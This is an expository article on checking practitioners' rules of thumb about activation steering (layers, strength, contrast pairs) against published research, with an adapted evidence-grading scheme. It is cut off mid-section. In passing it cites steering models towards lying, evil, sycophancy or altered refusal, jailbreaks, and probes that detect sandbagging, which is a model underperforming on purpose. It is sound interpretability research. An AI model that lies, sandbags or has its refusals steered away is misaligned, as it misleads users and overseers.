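# Validating Practitioner Folklore about Language Model Internals against the Published Record

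## What is practitioner folklore about language model internals, and where does it come from?

Practitioner folklore about language model internals is the rules of thumb that people who work with these models follow without citing a test. The internals are the numbers a model computes between receiving a text and producing one. A typical rule concerns where in the model to intervene, how strongly to intervene, or how many example prompts to prepare. Such a rule may well be correct, since "folklore" describes how people came to believe it, and a rule that nobody has tested has not been refuted.

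### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (several thousand in the models discussed here), and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42. Each layer computes a result from the vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

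An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer for a given token. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) liken it to the intermediate memory of a program in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. The model's weights are numbers fixed by training, so they stay the same from one text to the next, while activations change with every token.

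Prompting changes only the input text and needs no access to the model's internals. Prompting rules are still indirectly about those internals. For example, a user who promises a chatbot a tip for a good answer is guessing that the model will process the promise in a way that improves its answer.

Probing reads a model's internals with a probe, a small classifier that estimates from an activation whether some property is present, such as whether a statement is true. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines the simplest version as p = σ(w·h). The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight in w and sums the products, and the function σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

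To change a model's behavior by steering, the user adds a fixed vector to its activations while it runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes this as adding a learned bias to the residual stream. Unlike fine-tuning, steering doesn't change the model's weights.

### The steering formula

Suppose someone wants a model to sound happier. She writes contrast pairs, matched prompts that differ in one property: one prompt of each pair tells the model to act happy, the other tells it to act sad. She runs them all through the model and records the activation at one layer for each. Then she averages the happy activations, averages the sad ones and subtracts. The difference is the steering vector, v. When the model later writes new text, she adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

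h′ = h + a·v

v = (mean of h on the positive prompts) − (mean of h on the negative prompts)

The number a is the steering strength. A positive a pushes the activation towards "happy", a negative one towards "sad".

For example, in two dimensions, if the positive prompts have a mean activation of (3, 1) and the negative prompts have a mean of (1, 1), then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). Adding v to a new activation h = (0, 2) with a strength of 1.5 gives (0, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 2). The first coordinate increases by 3, and the second doesn't change because its mean is the same for both sets of prompts.

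That agreement depends on the wording of the prompts. If the happy prompts had also been longer than the sad ones, and the second coordinate reflected length, the positive mean might have been (3, 2). The vector would then be (2, 1) and the steered activation (3, 3.5), so a user trying to add cheerfulness would also have increased the length coordinate.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) covers other ways to compute the steering vector v, including subtracting the activations of a single pair, averaging the differences over many pairs, and running principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and the first of these, called the first principal component, becomes v.

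The effect of a given strength depends on how the vector is made. A principal component always has length one, and Wu and colleagues rescale their difference of means to length one too. Rescaling the toy vector this way turns (2, 0) into (1, 0), so a strength of 1.5 moves the activation only to (1.5, 2), half as far as before. Two people who both report "strength 2" may therefore have pushed their models by quite different amounts.

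The formula doesn't specify the layer, the number of contrast pairs, how to compute v, the token positions at which to add it, or the value of a. Anyone who wants to steer a model has to choose all of these. People mostly take them from copied code, a blog post, or what their own research group and its predecessors have always done.

### Library defaults

In January 2024 the programmer Theia Vogel published *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip* on her site, vgel.me, along with repeng, a Python library for making steering vectors (she calls them control vectors). She built on methods and code that researchers at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere released in October 2023. Her post is a tutorial with a complete script. It pairs an "honest" persona with an "untruthful" one, has each begin statements from a list of about 300 simple facts, and computes a vector in about a minute.

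Vogel then asked Mistral-7B what it would tell the boss if it were late for work because of a party the night before. Without steering, the model offered an apology. With the honesty vector at strength −2, it proposed telling the boss that the sky was green. At −1.5 it gave a believable lie about a work event, and at +3 it got stuck in a loop of text about a global pandemic.

Three settings in the script matter for what came later. Vogel applied the vector at thirteen consecutive layers, 15 to 27 of Mistral's 32 counting from zero (`range(-5, -18, -1)` in the code), and gave no reason for the range. She used a single principal component because PCA "seemed to work well". She set the strength to 2, which she called "a good middle-of-the-road value".

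None of this is a fault in a tutorial. Vogel invites readers in a code comment to try other strengths, and she lists the wording of the contrast pairs among the open questions because she suspects her own phrasing was too obvious to be the best. But most of these caveats are in the prose around the script, so someone who copies the code gets the layer range and the principal component with no sign of how lightly she chose them.

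The copies are easy to find. The package page for repeng on PyPI, *representation engineering / control vectors*, repeats the layer range exactly and uses strengths of −2.2, 1 and 2.2, although the sample output at 2.2 ends in a long string of repeated letters. A version of repeng on Replicate, a model-hosting service, has Vogel's two example personas as the default values of its input fields, so a user who leaves them unchanged steers for honesty using Vogel's wording.

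Some of Vogel's choices reappear in a later library. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, name repeng as one of two existing packages. Their own library computes vectors by PCA by default, with difference of means as an option. Its default prompt begins "Act as if you are extremely", which is nearly the template in several of Vogel's examples. Their main demonstration uses the same version of Mistral-7B as Vogel but different settings, steering at layers 10 to 19 with a strength of 1.

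The resemblance may not all be due to Vogel, since Siddique and colleagues trace their PCA method to the same October 2023 work she drew on. Either way, the rule in circulation is that one principal component of the differences is enough.

The number of people who follow it is hard to estimate. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 493 stars and 40 forks for repeng in December 2024, but these counts measure attention better than use. The developer Simon Willison also passed on the single-component recipe in his February 2024 blog post *Representation Engineering*, calling Vogel's explanation "delightfully clear".

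### Blog posts

Vogel's settings became rules, although she didn't state them as rules. *Activation Steering in 2026* (Mitra, 2026) gives explicit rules with numbers, which practitioners seldom do. Mitra published the guide in February 2026, after several months of building steering vectors on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B for work on AI agent safety. Mitra complains that every paper tells the reader to choose the right layer "and then hand-waves about how".

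To choose a layer for steering, Mitra's guide recommends starting at about 75% of the model's depth, trying the five layers on either side, and keeping the one that changes behaviour most cleanly with the least damage to the text. Mitra also recommends writing 50 to 100 contrast pairs and starting at strength 1 with 20 to 30 test prompts, then doubling the strength if nothing happens or halving it if the output gets worse. Mitra expects to need a strength between 1.5 and 4 to make a model refuse more requests, and between 0.5 and 1.5 to make it express more uncertainty. A layer where a probe can easily read a property may be a poor place to inject a vector, so on Mistral-7B Mitra suggests layer 30 for detection and layers 24 to 26 for steering.

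Numbers like these make the guide unusually useful as a record of folklore because other people can test them, but they are still one practitioner's experience. Mitra gives the strength ranges without the scores behind them, cites no test for the 75% rule, and tells readers not to trust anyone's choice of layer, "including mine". Some of the advice does rest on published work. Mitra thought it was a bug when a higher strength produced a weaker effect, until a theoretical paper from the same month described the pattern across eleven models. Because that advice has a cited test, it isn't folklore as defined here.

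### Lab lore

Lab lore is what members of a research group tell each other about settings. Most of it is never recorded, and the part that gets published is usually a short phrase in a methods section.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark for steering and ran it on three models. They searched for the best steering strength separately for every concept, on data they had set aside for the purpose. The layer got one sentence in an appendix. "Following prior work", they steered at "a single mid-to-late layer", and they named one layer for each model. Set beside Mitra's starting points, the choices look like this:

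| Model | Total layers | Mitra's starting layers | Layer used by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 30–36 | 20 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 20–24 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 24–28 | 12 |

The two columns never overlap. The twelfth layer of 32 is under 40% of the way through the model, so "mid-to-late" is a loose description of it. We can't tell from the table who is right, because the behaviours and the ways of computing the vector differ, and both choices might work. But two competent groups, working on the same models within weeks of each other, had inherited or formed different ideas about which layers to steer.

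Xu and colleagues cite three papers as the "prior work" behind their choice of layer. One of them, *AXBENCH*, supports that choice only partly, because Wu and colleagues ran its experiments only on Gemma models. On Gemma-2-9B they used layers 20 and 31, with concept lists from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features). This is a precedent for layer 20, though Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen it more because concept lists were available than because they had searched for the best place to steer. *AXBENCH* offers no precedent for Qwen or Llama. Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that steering results depend on the layer.

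*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models that generate amino acid sequences, treats strength similarly. It sets a = 1 in all its main experiments "for simplicity", but it also separately tests how sensitive the results are to other values, so a reader can judge how much the simplification matters. The benchmark has no such check for its layer.

### Why the rules arise

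Methods for steering language models have spread faster than tests of them. Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers on controlling models through their internals. They reported that over 100 had appeared within a single year and that the field had no systematic account. At about the same time, Wu and colleagues could find no benchmark that compared the main techniques directly. Someone choosing between PCA and a difference of means in 2024 could find plenty of demonstrations but very few comparisons of the two.

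Steering code will not run without a value for every setting. Making a vector takes about a minute with repeng, but choosing its settings carefully takes far longer. Mitra recommends testing five candidate layers and six strengths, with 30 prompts at each strength. Running every combination produces 900 steered responses, before any check for side effects. Mitra estimates that the whole procedure takes about two hours on one graphics processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is manageable for one vector, but a user who has a dozen behaviours to steer on several models will want a starting point, and can take one from somebody else's script.

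A borrowed setting also tends to look as if it works, because steering at almost any reasonable strength visibly changes the text. A user who sees a single striking output, like the green sky in Vogel's example, has little reason to ask whether another layer would have worked better.

Researchers also have a more respectable reason to copy. When a new study uses the same layer as earlier ones, readers can compare the results more easily. But this leaves the inherited choice of layer untested. Further studies at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, for example, add to what people know about that layer but not about layer 30.

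## How can a rule of thumb be turned into a testable claim and its evidence graded?

A rule of thumb usually leaves out most of what a test needs. "Steer at the late layers" doesn't specify the models, the behaviours or what the late layers are supposed to be better than, so a sympathetic reader can take almost any experiment as agreeing with it. Turning such a rule into a claim that could fail, and then judging the claim, takes six steps:

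1. Record the rule in its author's own words, with any conditions attached.
2. State the models, the intervention, the comparison, the outcome and the scope.
3. Write down, before looking at results, what would refute the claim.
4. Search for tests under several names.
5. Grade the evidence.
6. Give a verdict.

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), a manual for rating medical evidence, describes a routine much like step 2. It tells reviewers to define the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes, and warns against two common mistakes, leaving out harms and overlooking relevant alternatives. Someone testing a steering rule can make both mistakes by ignoring damage to the text and trying only the recommended layers.

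### Translating the 75% rule

Mitra's rule about layers in *Activation Steering in 2026* begins "Start at ~75% depth. Sweep ±5 layers." On Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, that means starting at layer 24 and searching layers 19 to 29. Without the sweep, the rule is much bolder because it picks out a single layer.

In a later checklist in the guide, Mitra gives a second version of the rule, which is to try layers at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the depth, or roughly layers 16, 19, 22, 26 and 29 of Mistral-7B. The first version's search range excludes layer 16. A tester has to choose one version and say which; the translation here uses the ±5 version.

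The test uses the three models on which Mitra reports experiments. The guide also recommends layers for Llama-3.1-8B, but Mitra doesn't list it among the models tested, so a result on Llama would show whether the rule extends beyond its original evidence. The intervention is a difference-of-means vector, made from 50 to 100 contrast pairs and added at one layer. The scope is refusal and tone, because Mitra expects the middle layers to suit some other behaviours, such as expressing uncertainty. The tester has to fix this scope at the start, because excluding uncertainty only after the rule had failed on it would protect the rule.

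The comparison is a full sweep, in which the tester steers at every layer in turn. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a sweep in which the researchers trained a steering vector at one layer at a time, because training vectors at all layers together had made it hard to attribute an improvement to any one layer. They treat each layer's score as an upper bound on what a single added vector can achieve there. Because their vectors come from training and Mitra's come from contrast pairs, a tester of the 75% rule could copy the design but would need new scores.

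The outcome is harder to define, because changing behaviour cleanly can conflict with keeping the text undamaged. A fairer test than using the same strength at every layer is to allow every layer the same loss of fluency and compare how much the behaviour changes. Mitra finds Gemma-2-9B very sensitive to strength at early layers, so steering at an early layer might produce gibberish at strength 2 but work well at 0.5.

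Let B(k, a) be the change in behaviour from steering at layer k with strength a, and F(k, a) the loss of fluency. The tester sets a limit f on that loss, for example 5 more incoherent responses per hundred. The score of a layer is then

S(k) = the largest B(k, a) among strengths a for which F(k, a) ≤ f

Suppose that, at this limit, steering at layer 24 raises refusals by 40 percentage points and steering at layer 14 raises them by 42. Layer 14 is the best in the model, so a strict version of the rule fails. But few practitioners would care about two points, and a second run might reverse the order. A more useful claim allows some slack:

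*On Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, for refusal and for tone, the best layer within five layers of 75% depth scores at least 95% as high as the best layer anywhere in the model.*

With these invented numbers the claim holds, because 40 is just over 95% of 42. If layer 14 had reached 60 points, the claim would have failed. The tester should also choose layers and strengths on one set of prompts and score them on another. Trying 32 layers at six strengths gives 192 combinations, and the best of them will look good partly by luck.

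Testing two behaviours in each of three models gives six cases. The search covers 11 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, so if every layer were equally likely to be best, it would include the best one about a third of the time. Luck alone would therefore produce about two successes, and a tester might decide in advance that four failures would refute the rule. Even three successes would be weak support, and it helps to test a rival rule with a search of the same width. "Start at half depth" is an obvious candidate because it would cover all three layers that Xu and colleagues used in their benchmark, while the 75% rule covers none of them.

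### Searching for tests

A search for "75% depth" would miss most of the relevant work because sources describe layer depth and steering in different terms. *Activation Steering* (2026), a post on the personal blog TJF.lol, refers to a "literature-recommended ~80% depth" and reports better results from early layers on one Qwen model. Xu and colleagues wrote of a "mid-to-late layer". Steering also has several names, including control vectors, activation addition and representation engineering, and many studies report a layer sweep in an appendix without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

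The searcher should also search for the opposite of the rule, here with phrases like "early layers outperform". People trying to confirm a rule tend to search in the rule's own words, which favours pages by people who already follow it. A list of the search terms and dates lets others judge how thorough the search was, which matters most when it finds nothing.

### Three kinds of causal claim

A study on the right topic may still answer a different kind of question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the ladder, pairs the rungs with seeing, doing and imagining. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to language models and use refusal as their running example.

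On the association rung, researchers only observe. They collect prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, record the activation h at some layer, and ask whether h helps to predict the refusal y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

An accurate probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but researchers need more evidence before they can say that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

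On the intervention rung, researchers replace the activation with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare the rate of refusal, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate, p(y). The "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves. If the rates differ, changing the activation at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't show that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might produce the same effect, or that the change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal). Adding a steering vector is also an intervention.

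A counterfactual question and its answer concern a single run of the model. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on one prompt, researchers might ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse that prompt.

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next, as a medical example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows. In the paper's invented population, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one.

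The reversal happens because some patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with that symptom. Most people who take the drug would therefore have done well anyway, while it harms the rest. Nobody could discover this from the survival rates alone.

A probe can mislead in the same way. Suppose an early layer detects that a prompt mentions weapons, and this affects both the activation at layer 20 and, by a separate route, the decision to refuse. A probe at layer 20 would predict refusal well, yet changing the activation there might not affect refusal. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all causal systems, data from one rung can't answer every question on the higher rungs. Researchers can sometimes answer the remaining questions by using outside knowledge of what causes what,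 but not by collecting more data of the same kind.

The step from intervention to counterfactual is more debatable for language models than for patients. A doctor can't go back and withhold a drug that a patient has already taken, but a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and all the random choices fixed. The rerun seems to answer the counterfactual question directly, but Joshi and colleagues object that the researcher also needs an account of what should stay fixed when the activation changes. They leave open when an ordinary intervention gives the counterfactual answer. The rerun shows what the model would have written with different numbers at that layer, but not whether those numbers represent "refusal", and most counterfactual claims in the field are about such concepts.

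The wording of a claim doesn't always show which rung it belongs on. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung in their codebook for an audit of 186 published claims, but their checklist for other researchers requires only association for "X encodes Y". A grader should therefore check what a claim predicts, and rewrite the claim if that is unclear.

Most rules about steering vectors are claims about intervention. They predict what will happen when someone adds a vector, so a steering experiment can test them. The usual mistake is to support them with probes, for example by steering at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Mitra could detect an intention to sandbag (underperform on purpose) at layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B, far earlier than the layers the guide recommends for steering that model.

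### How medicine grades evidence

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating how much confidence a body of medical evidence deserves. A working group of health researchers has developed it since 2000. Its 2013 handbook is still partly in use, but Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, expects a new GRADE Book to replace it fully by the end of 2026.

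The system has four levels, each with its own wording. The wording in the last column follows examples in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, an overview of medical reviews.

| Grade | Meaning | Wording of a result |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate | "reduces the risk" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces the risk" |
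| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may reduce the risk" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "the effects are very uncertain" |

Reviewers give one grade to all the evidence on an outcome, so a trial that measures several outcomes can contribute to different grades. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of trials in which everyone knows who received the treatment. Knowing this can bias the diagnosis of a stroke, but hardly the recording of a death. Similarly, if researchers in a steering study counted every refusal but checked the quality of the text only briefly, the study could offer good evidence about refusals and poor evidence about fluency.

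The starting level depends on the type of study. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence that includes observational data starts at low, because hidden differences between the groups may explain the result. Reviewers can then lower the grade for five reasons:

- flaws in the design or conduct of the studies (risk of bias)
- results that disagree with each other (inconsistency)
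- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question (indirectness)
- too little data for a precise estimate (imprecision)
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished (publication bias)

Reviewers can lower a grade by one or two levels for each problem with the evidence, but never below very low, according to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). They can raise a grade when the effect is very large, when a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or when any likely bias would have hidden the effect.

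Grading evidence requires judgment. Schünemann and colleagues imagine a body of evidence with slight problems in three respects. One reviewer might keep its rating at high and another might lower it to moderate, and both could defend their decision. Each would have to explain the decision in a footnote, and the handbook's editors consider this openness the main merit of the system.

GRADE has no separate grade for expert opinion, so reviewers ask what evidence the expert is relying on. Mitra's strength ranges, published without the scores behind them, would count as something like a doctor's notes on a series of patients, which usually rate very low. GRADE also separates confidence in the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. No randomised trial has compared prompt and delayed antibiotics for severe infection, yet Schünemann and colleagues expect any panel to strongly recommend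 prompt treatment. Similarly, a user may sensibly start from a poorly tested layer when the result is easy to check.

### Adapting the grades to model internals

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* discourages modified versions of the system and lists the requirements reviewers must meet before saying they used it. The scheme below is the author's own adaptation, not a standard in the field. It doesn't meet those requirements and shouldn't be called GRADE.

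GRADE's starting levels would do little to distinguish strong steering experiments from weak ones. A researcher can run every prompt both with and without the steering vector, so nearly all of these experiments would start at "high". Their weaknesses tend to be in the choice of models, baselines and prompts.

The adaptation first requires that evidence come from at least the same rung as the claim, since lower-rung evidence doesn't count as a test of it. This is stricter than GRADE, which admits observational evidence at a low grade because many medical trials would be unethical or take decades. The stricter rule is practical here because anyone with a model's weights can usually try the intervention in an afternoon. If only lower-rung evidence exists, the grader can weaken the claim to fit it ("refusal is decodable at layer 20") or leave the original claim ungraded.

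Evidence that meets this condition starts at high and loses one level for each of these shortcomings:

- All the results come from one model family, although the claim covers more.
- The researchers had no adequate baseline, such as a random vector of the same length or a prompt that simply asks for the behaviour.
- They chose their settings on the same prompts that they used for scoring.
- Only one research group has reported the result.

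Suppose one group tests a claim about layers on Mistral and Qwen models, with a random-vector baseline and prompts held out for the final scoring. The evidence loses one level for lack of independent replication and ends at moderate, so the claim is "probably" true. If the group had used only Mistral and tuned the strength on the scoring prompts, the evidence would have lost three levels and ended at very low.

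The equal weights are crude because a careful study of one model family can deserve more trust than careless work on four, and two families that share an architecture and much of their training data are hardly independent. A grader who departs from the count for such reasons should say so, as GRADE reviewers do.

### Five verdicts

The grade expresses confidence, and the verdict says which way the evidence points.

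| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | Tests across the claimed scope agree with the rule |
| Supported within limits | The rule holds for particular models, tasks or settings, and outside them it fails or has no test |
| Contested | Tests of similar quality disagree, and no known difference between them explains why |
| Contradicted | Tests that could have found the effect found none, or found the opposite |
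| Untested | A search found no published test on the claim's own rung |

A rule is supported within limits if it works on Gemma but fails on Qwen, and both results recur. It is contested if two groups get opposite results on the same Gemma model with the same method. An untested rule may still be true, and calling a rule contradicted requires a test with enough data. Ten prompts, for example, can't rule out a five-point change in refusals.

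A verdict on the translated claim may not apply to the slogan. Suppose a full sweep of Mistral-7B found layer 20 clearly the best in every case, with layer 24 far behind. This would support Mitra's rule, because layer 20 is within its search range, but contradict the shorter rule to steer at 75% depth.

### An attempt at grading prompting advice

A review of prompting advice, published on a personal website in March 2026, follows a similar procedure. The reviewer asked which popular techniques studies had found to be counterproductive and set out three rival answers: that several techniques do harm, that they generally help with rare exceptions, and that the effect depends on the model and task. Two searches returned 40 results. The reviewer selected 12 of them and eventually rated five sources for reliability and relevance.

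The reviewer reported the probability of the preferred answer ("likely", defined as 55–80%) separately from confidence in the assessment ("high"). The review also lists developments that should prompt a new search and evidence that is missing. For example, all the studies used multiple-choice questions, so they provided no evidence about longer writing. Few pages of practical advice include these useful details.

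The reviewer is more confident than the evidence justifies. The reviewer counts five independent sources, but three come from one research group and a fourth is a catalogue of techniques, which leaves two groups that ran tests. One of the main conclusions depends on a study that the reviewer listed but didn't rate. Almost any mixture of results would also have fit the preferred answer, that effects depend on context.

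## Which rules about building and applying a steering vector hold up?

Of five common steering rules, published tests support one fairly well and two weakly. The other two, about how many contrast pairs to use and how long the effect lasts, come from one practitioner's experience. The relevant studies addressed other questions, so they don't settle whether either rule holds.

| Rule | Verdict | Evidence grade |
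|---|---|---|
| Start at about 75% of the model's depth | Supported within limits: fits Qwen models better than Llama or Mistral | Very low |
| More strength gives more effect | Supported within limits: true until the text breaks down | Moderate |
| One principal component is enough | Supported within limits: similar trait scores on two models | Very low |
| Write 50 to 100 contrast pairs | No verdict | Ungraded |
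| The effect fades after 300 to 500 tokens | No verdict | Ungraded |

### Layer

Mitra's rule is to search within five layers of 75% depth, because late layers "work best for behavioral steering". Vogel's script steers thirteen layers at once. We can check Mitra's rule against the layers other people chose after searching.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, steered models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They used the layers that Chen and colleagues had found most effective in 2025, which were layer 16 for all three traits on Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives the best layers for sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal on a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. The table below combines the two lists, assuming the Llama, Mistral and Qwen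 models are the usual versions with 32, 32 and 28 layers. It also shows how well the rival rule from the previous section, "start at half depth", does with a search of the same width.

| Model | Best layers | Within 5 of 75% depth | Within 5 of half depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 16, 16, 16, 16, 14, 20, 10 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Mistral | 15, 19, 21, 8 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen | 20, 20, 16, 21, 14, 10, 20 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
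| Total | | 8 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

If every layer were equally likely to be best, each rule would get six or seven hits by chance. The 75% rule does only slightly better than that. It does worst on Llama, which Mitra didn't test. For refusal and sentiment, the behaviours closest to Mitra's own, the best layers fall inside the range on Qwen (20 and 21) but outside it on Mistral (8 and 15).

These counts are rough because several hits sit at the edge of a range, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* uses a special kind of vector instead of a plain difference of means. Even the best layer can steer badly. The best layer for refusal on Qwen still had a 71% "anti-steer rate", a measure of how often steering backfires. Neither list includes scores for the other layers, so a user who follows Mitra's rule on Mistral might lose a lot or almost nothing.

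Heyman and Vandeputte also list the layers that worked best when Stolfo and colleagues steered models to follow 26 instructions about format and language, such as answering in Hindi or avoiding commas. Only 3 of the 26 fall in the 75% range on Mistral-7B, and only 3 on Gemma-2-9B. But the listed layer is exactly halfway through the model for 21 instructions on Mistral (layer 16) and 15 on Gemma (layer 21). The halfway layer appears so often that it may have been the default when no layer clearly worked best, which would make the list weaker evidence.

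In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, or 41% depth, but this is probably not another counterexample. They were studying how models recover from steering towards irrelevant topics, and they chose that layer after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries. They suspect that steering early leaves the model more computation to correct the disturbance. If so, layer 33 is a poor choice for someone who wants the steering to last.

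How much the layer matters depends on the model. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, steered Llama-3-8B towards conscientiousness one layer at a time. Steering at layer 15 helped, but at early layers it did almost nothing, and at some others it made the model less conscientious. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B gave the desired answer an average probability of 85.2% across six personality tasks, and none of their methods for picking a single layer raised this above 85.9%. So the 75% rule may do little good even on Qwen, where it fits best.

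A cheap measurement may work better than any fixed depth. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, scored each layer using only the activations that they had already collected to build the vector. They placed every activation on the line through the two group means and compared the gap between the groups with the spread inside them:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(average of the two variances)

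Suppose the positives average +1 on this line and the negatives −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ = 2/0.5 = 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, then d′ = 1 and they overlap heavily.

A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs for each behaviour, while steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ took 15. On multiple-choice questions, across five behaviours and three models, the best of those three layers recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search. For open-ended answers, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on the tokens used to build the vector. The shortcut sometimes failed. For hallucination on Gemma-2-9B, it reached 76% accuracy, compared with 96% for the full search. The test sets were small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts per behaviour.

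Nguyen and colleagues got worse results with a similar separation score. On Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the layers it selected scored 61.1%, compared with 63.9% at randomly chosen layers and 64.3% without steering. They fixed the steering strength at 1, whereas Hundia and colleagues tuned it at every layer, which may explain the different results.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, instead measured how closely the individual difference vectors at a layer point the same way. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the vectors were most closely aligned cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by an average of 39.8%. They also found that different concepts peak at different layers, so a study that tests every concept at the same layer can make steering look worse than it is.

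The best layer to steer varies by prompt, so any fixed layer is a compromise. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, found the best layer for each question in 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. On average, it was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6.5 on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using each question's best layer raised steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer grows with steering strength, by 55% and 86% respectively. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers chose the layers after seeing the results. They then trained a small network to predict the layer from the prompt, and report that it consistently beat a fixed layer.

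Vogel's habit of steering several layers at once also has some support. With difference-of-means vectors on Llama-3-8B, one version of Nguyen and colleagues' method scored 82.7% when steering one layer, 87.1% with two and 84.7% with three. The drop at three layers is a reason to be cautious about steering thirteen.

### Strength

Vogel explains the strength setting as "how strongly the model is pushed to act in the appropriate way". Mitra's procedure, in which users double the strength when nothing happens, relies on a similar assumption. But Mitra has also seen extra strength weaken the effect, and cites *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) as confirmation, although that paper supports a narrower claim.

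Its theorems concern a simplified language model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept. Steering with strength a changes the probability p of each token z like this:

new p(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(a·M(z))

M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after the positive texts than after the negative ones, on a logarithmic scale. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Take an invented vocabulary of three words, with M = 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "table":

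| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% | under 1% | over 99% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls because "ecstatic" becomes more likely instead, but the total probability of joyful words never falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the probability of most single tokens peaks, while that of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

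When they then tested real models, the peaks in single-token probabilities appeared across models and concepts. To measure whole concepts, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of answers showing it mostly followed the S-curve, as Von Rütte and colleagues had found in 2024. In the exceptions, the steered model drifted into punctuation or other broken text that no longer showed the concept. Heyman and Vandeputte also found ranges where increasing the strength reduced both the trait and the coherence of the text. Mitra's experience is therefore believable, but it reflects what happens when steering goes too far rather than the usual relationship between strength and the concept.

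This evidence covers many models and comes from more than one group. Its grade is moderate rather than high because nobody can yet predict where the exceptions will occur.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering at any strength made models worse at predicting ordinary web text, measured over a million tokens. At small strengths, the damage grows with the square of the strength, so going from 0.5 to 1 roughly quadruples it. At extreme strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. They suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model still writes properly, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the damage within a set limit.

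Raw strengths don't transfer well between models, layers or vectors. A more comparable number is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's length:

relative strength = a · ‖v‖ / ‖h‖
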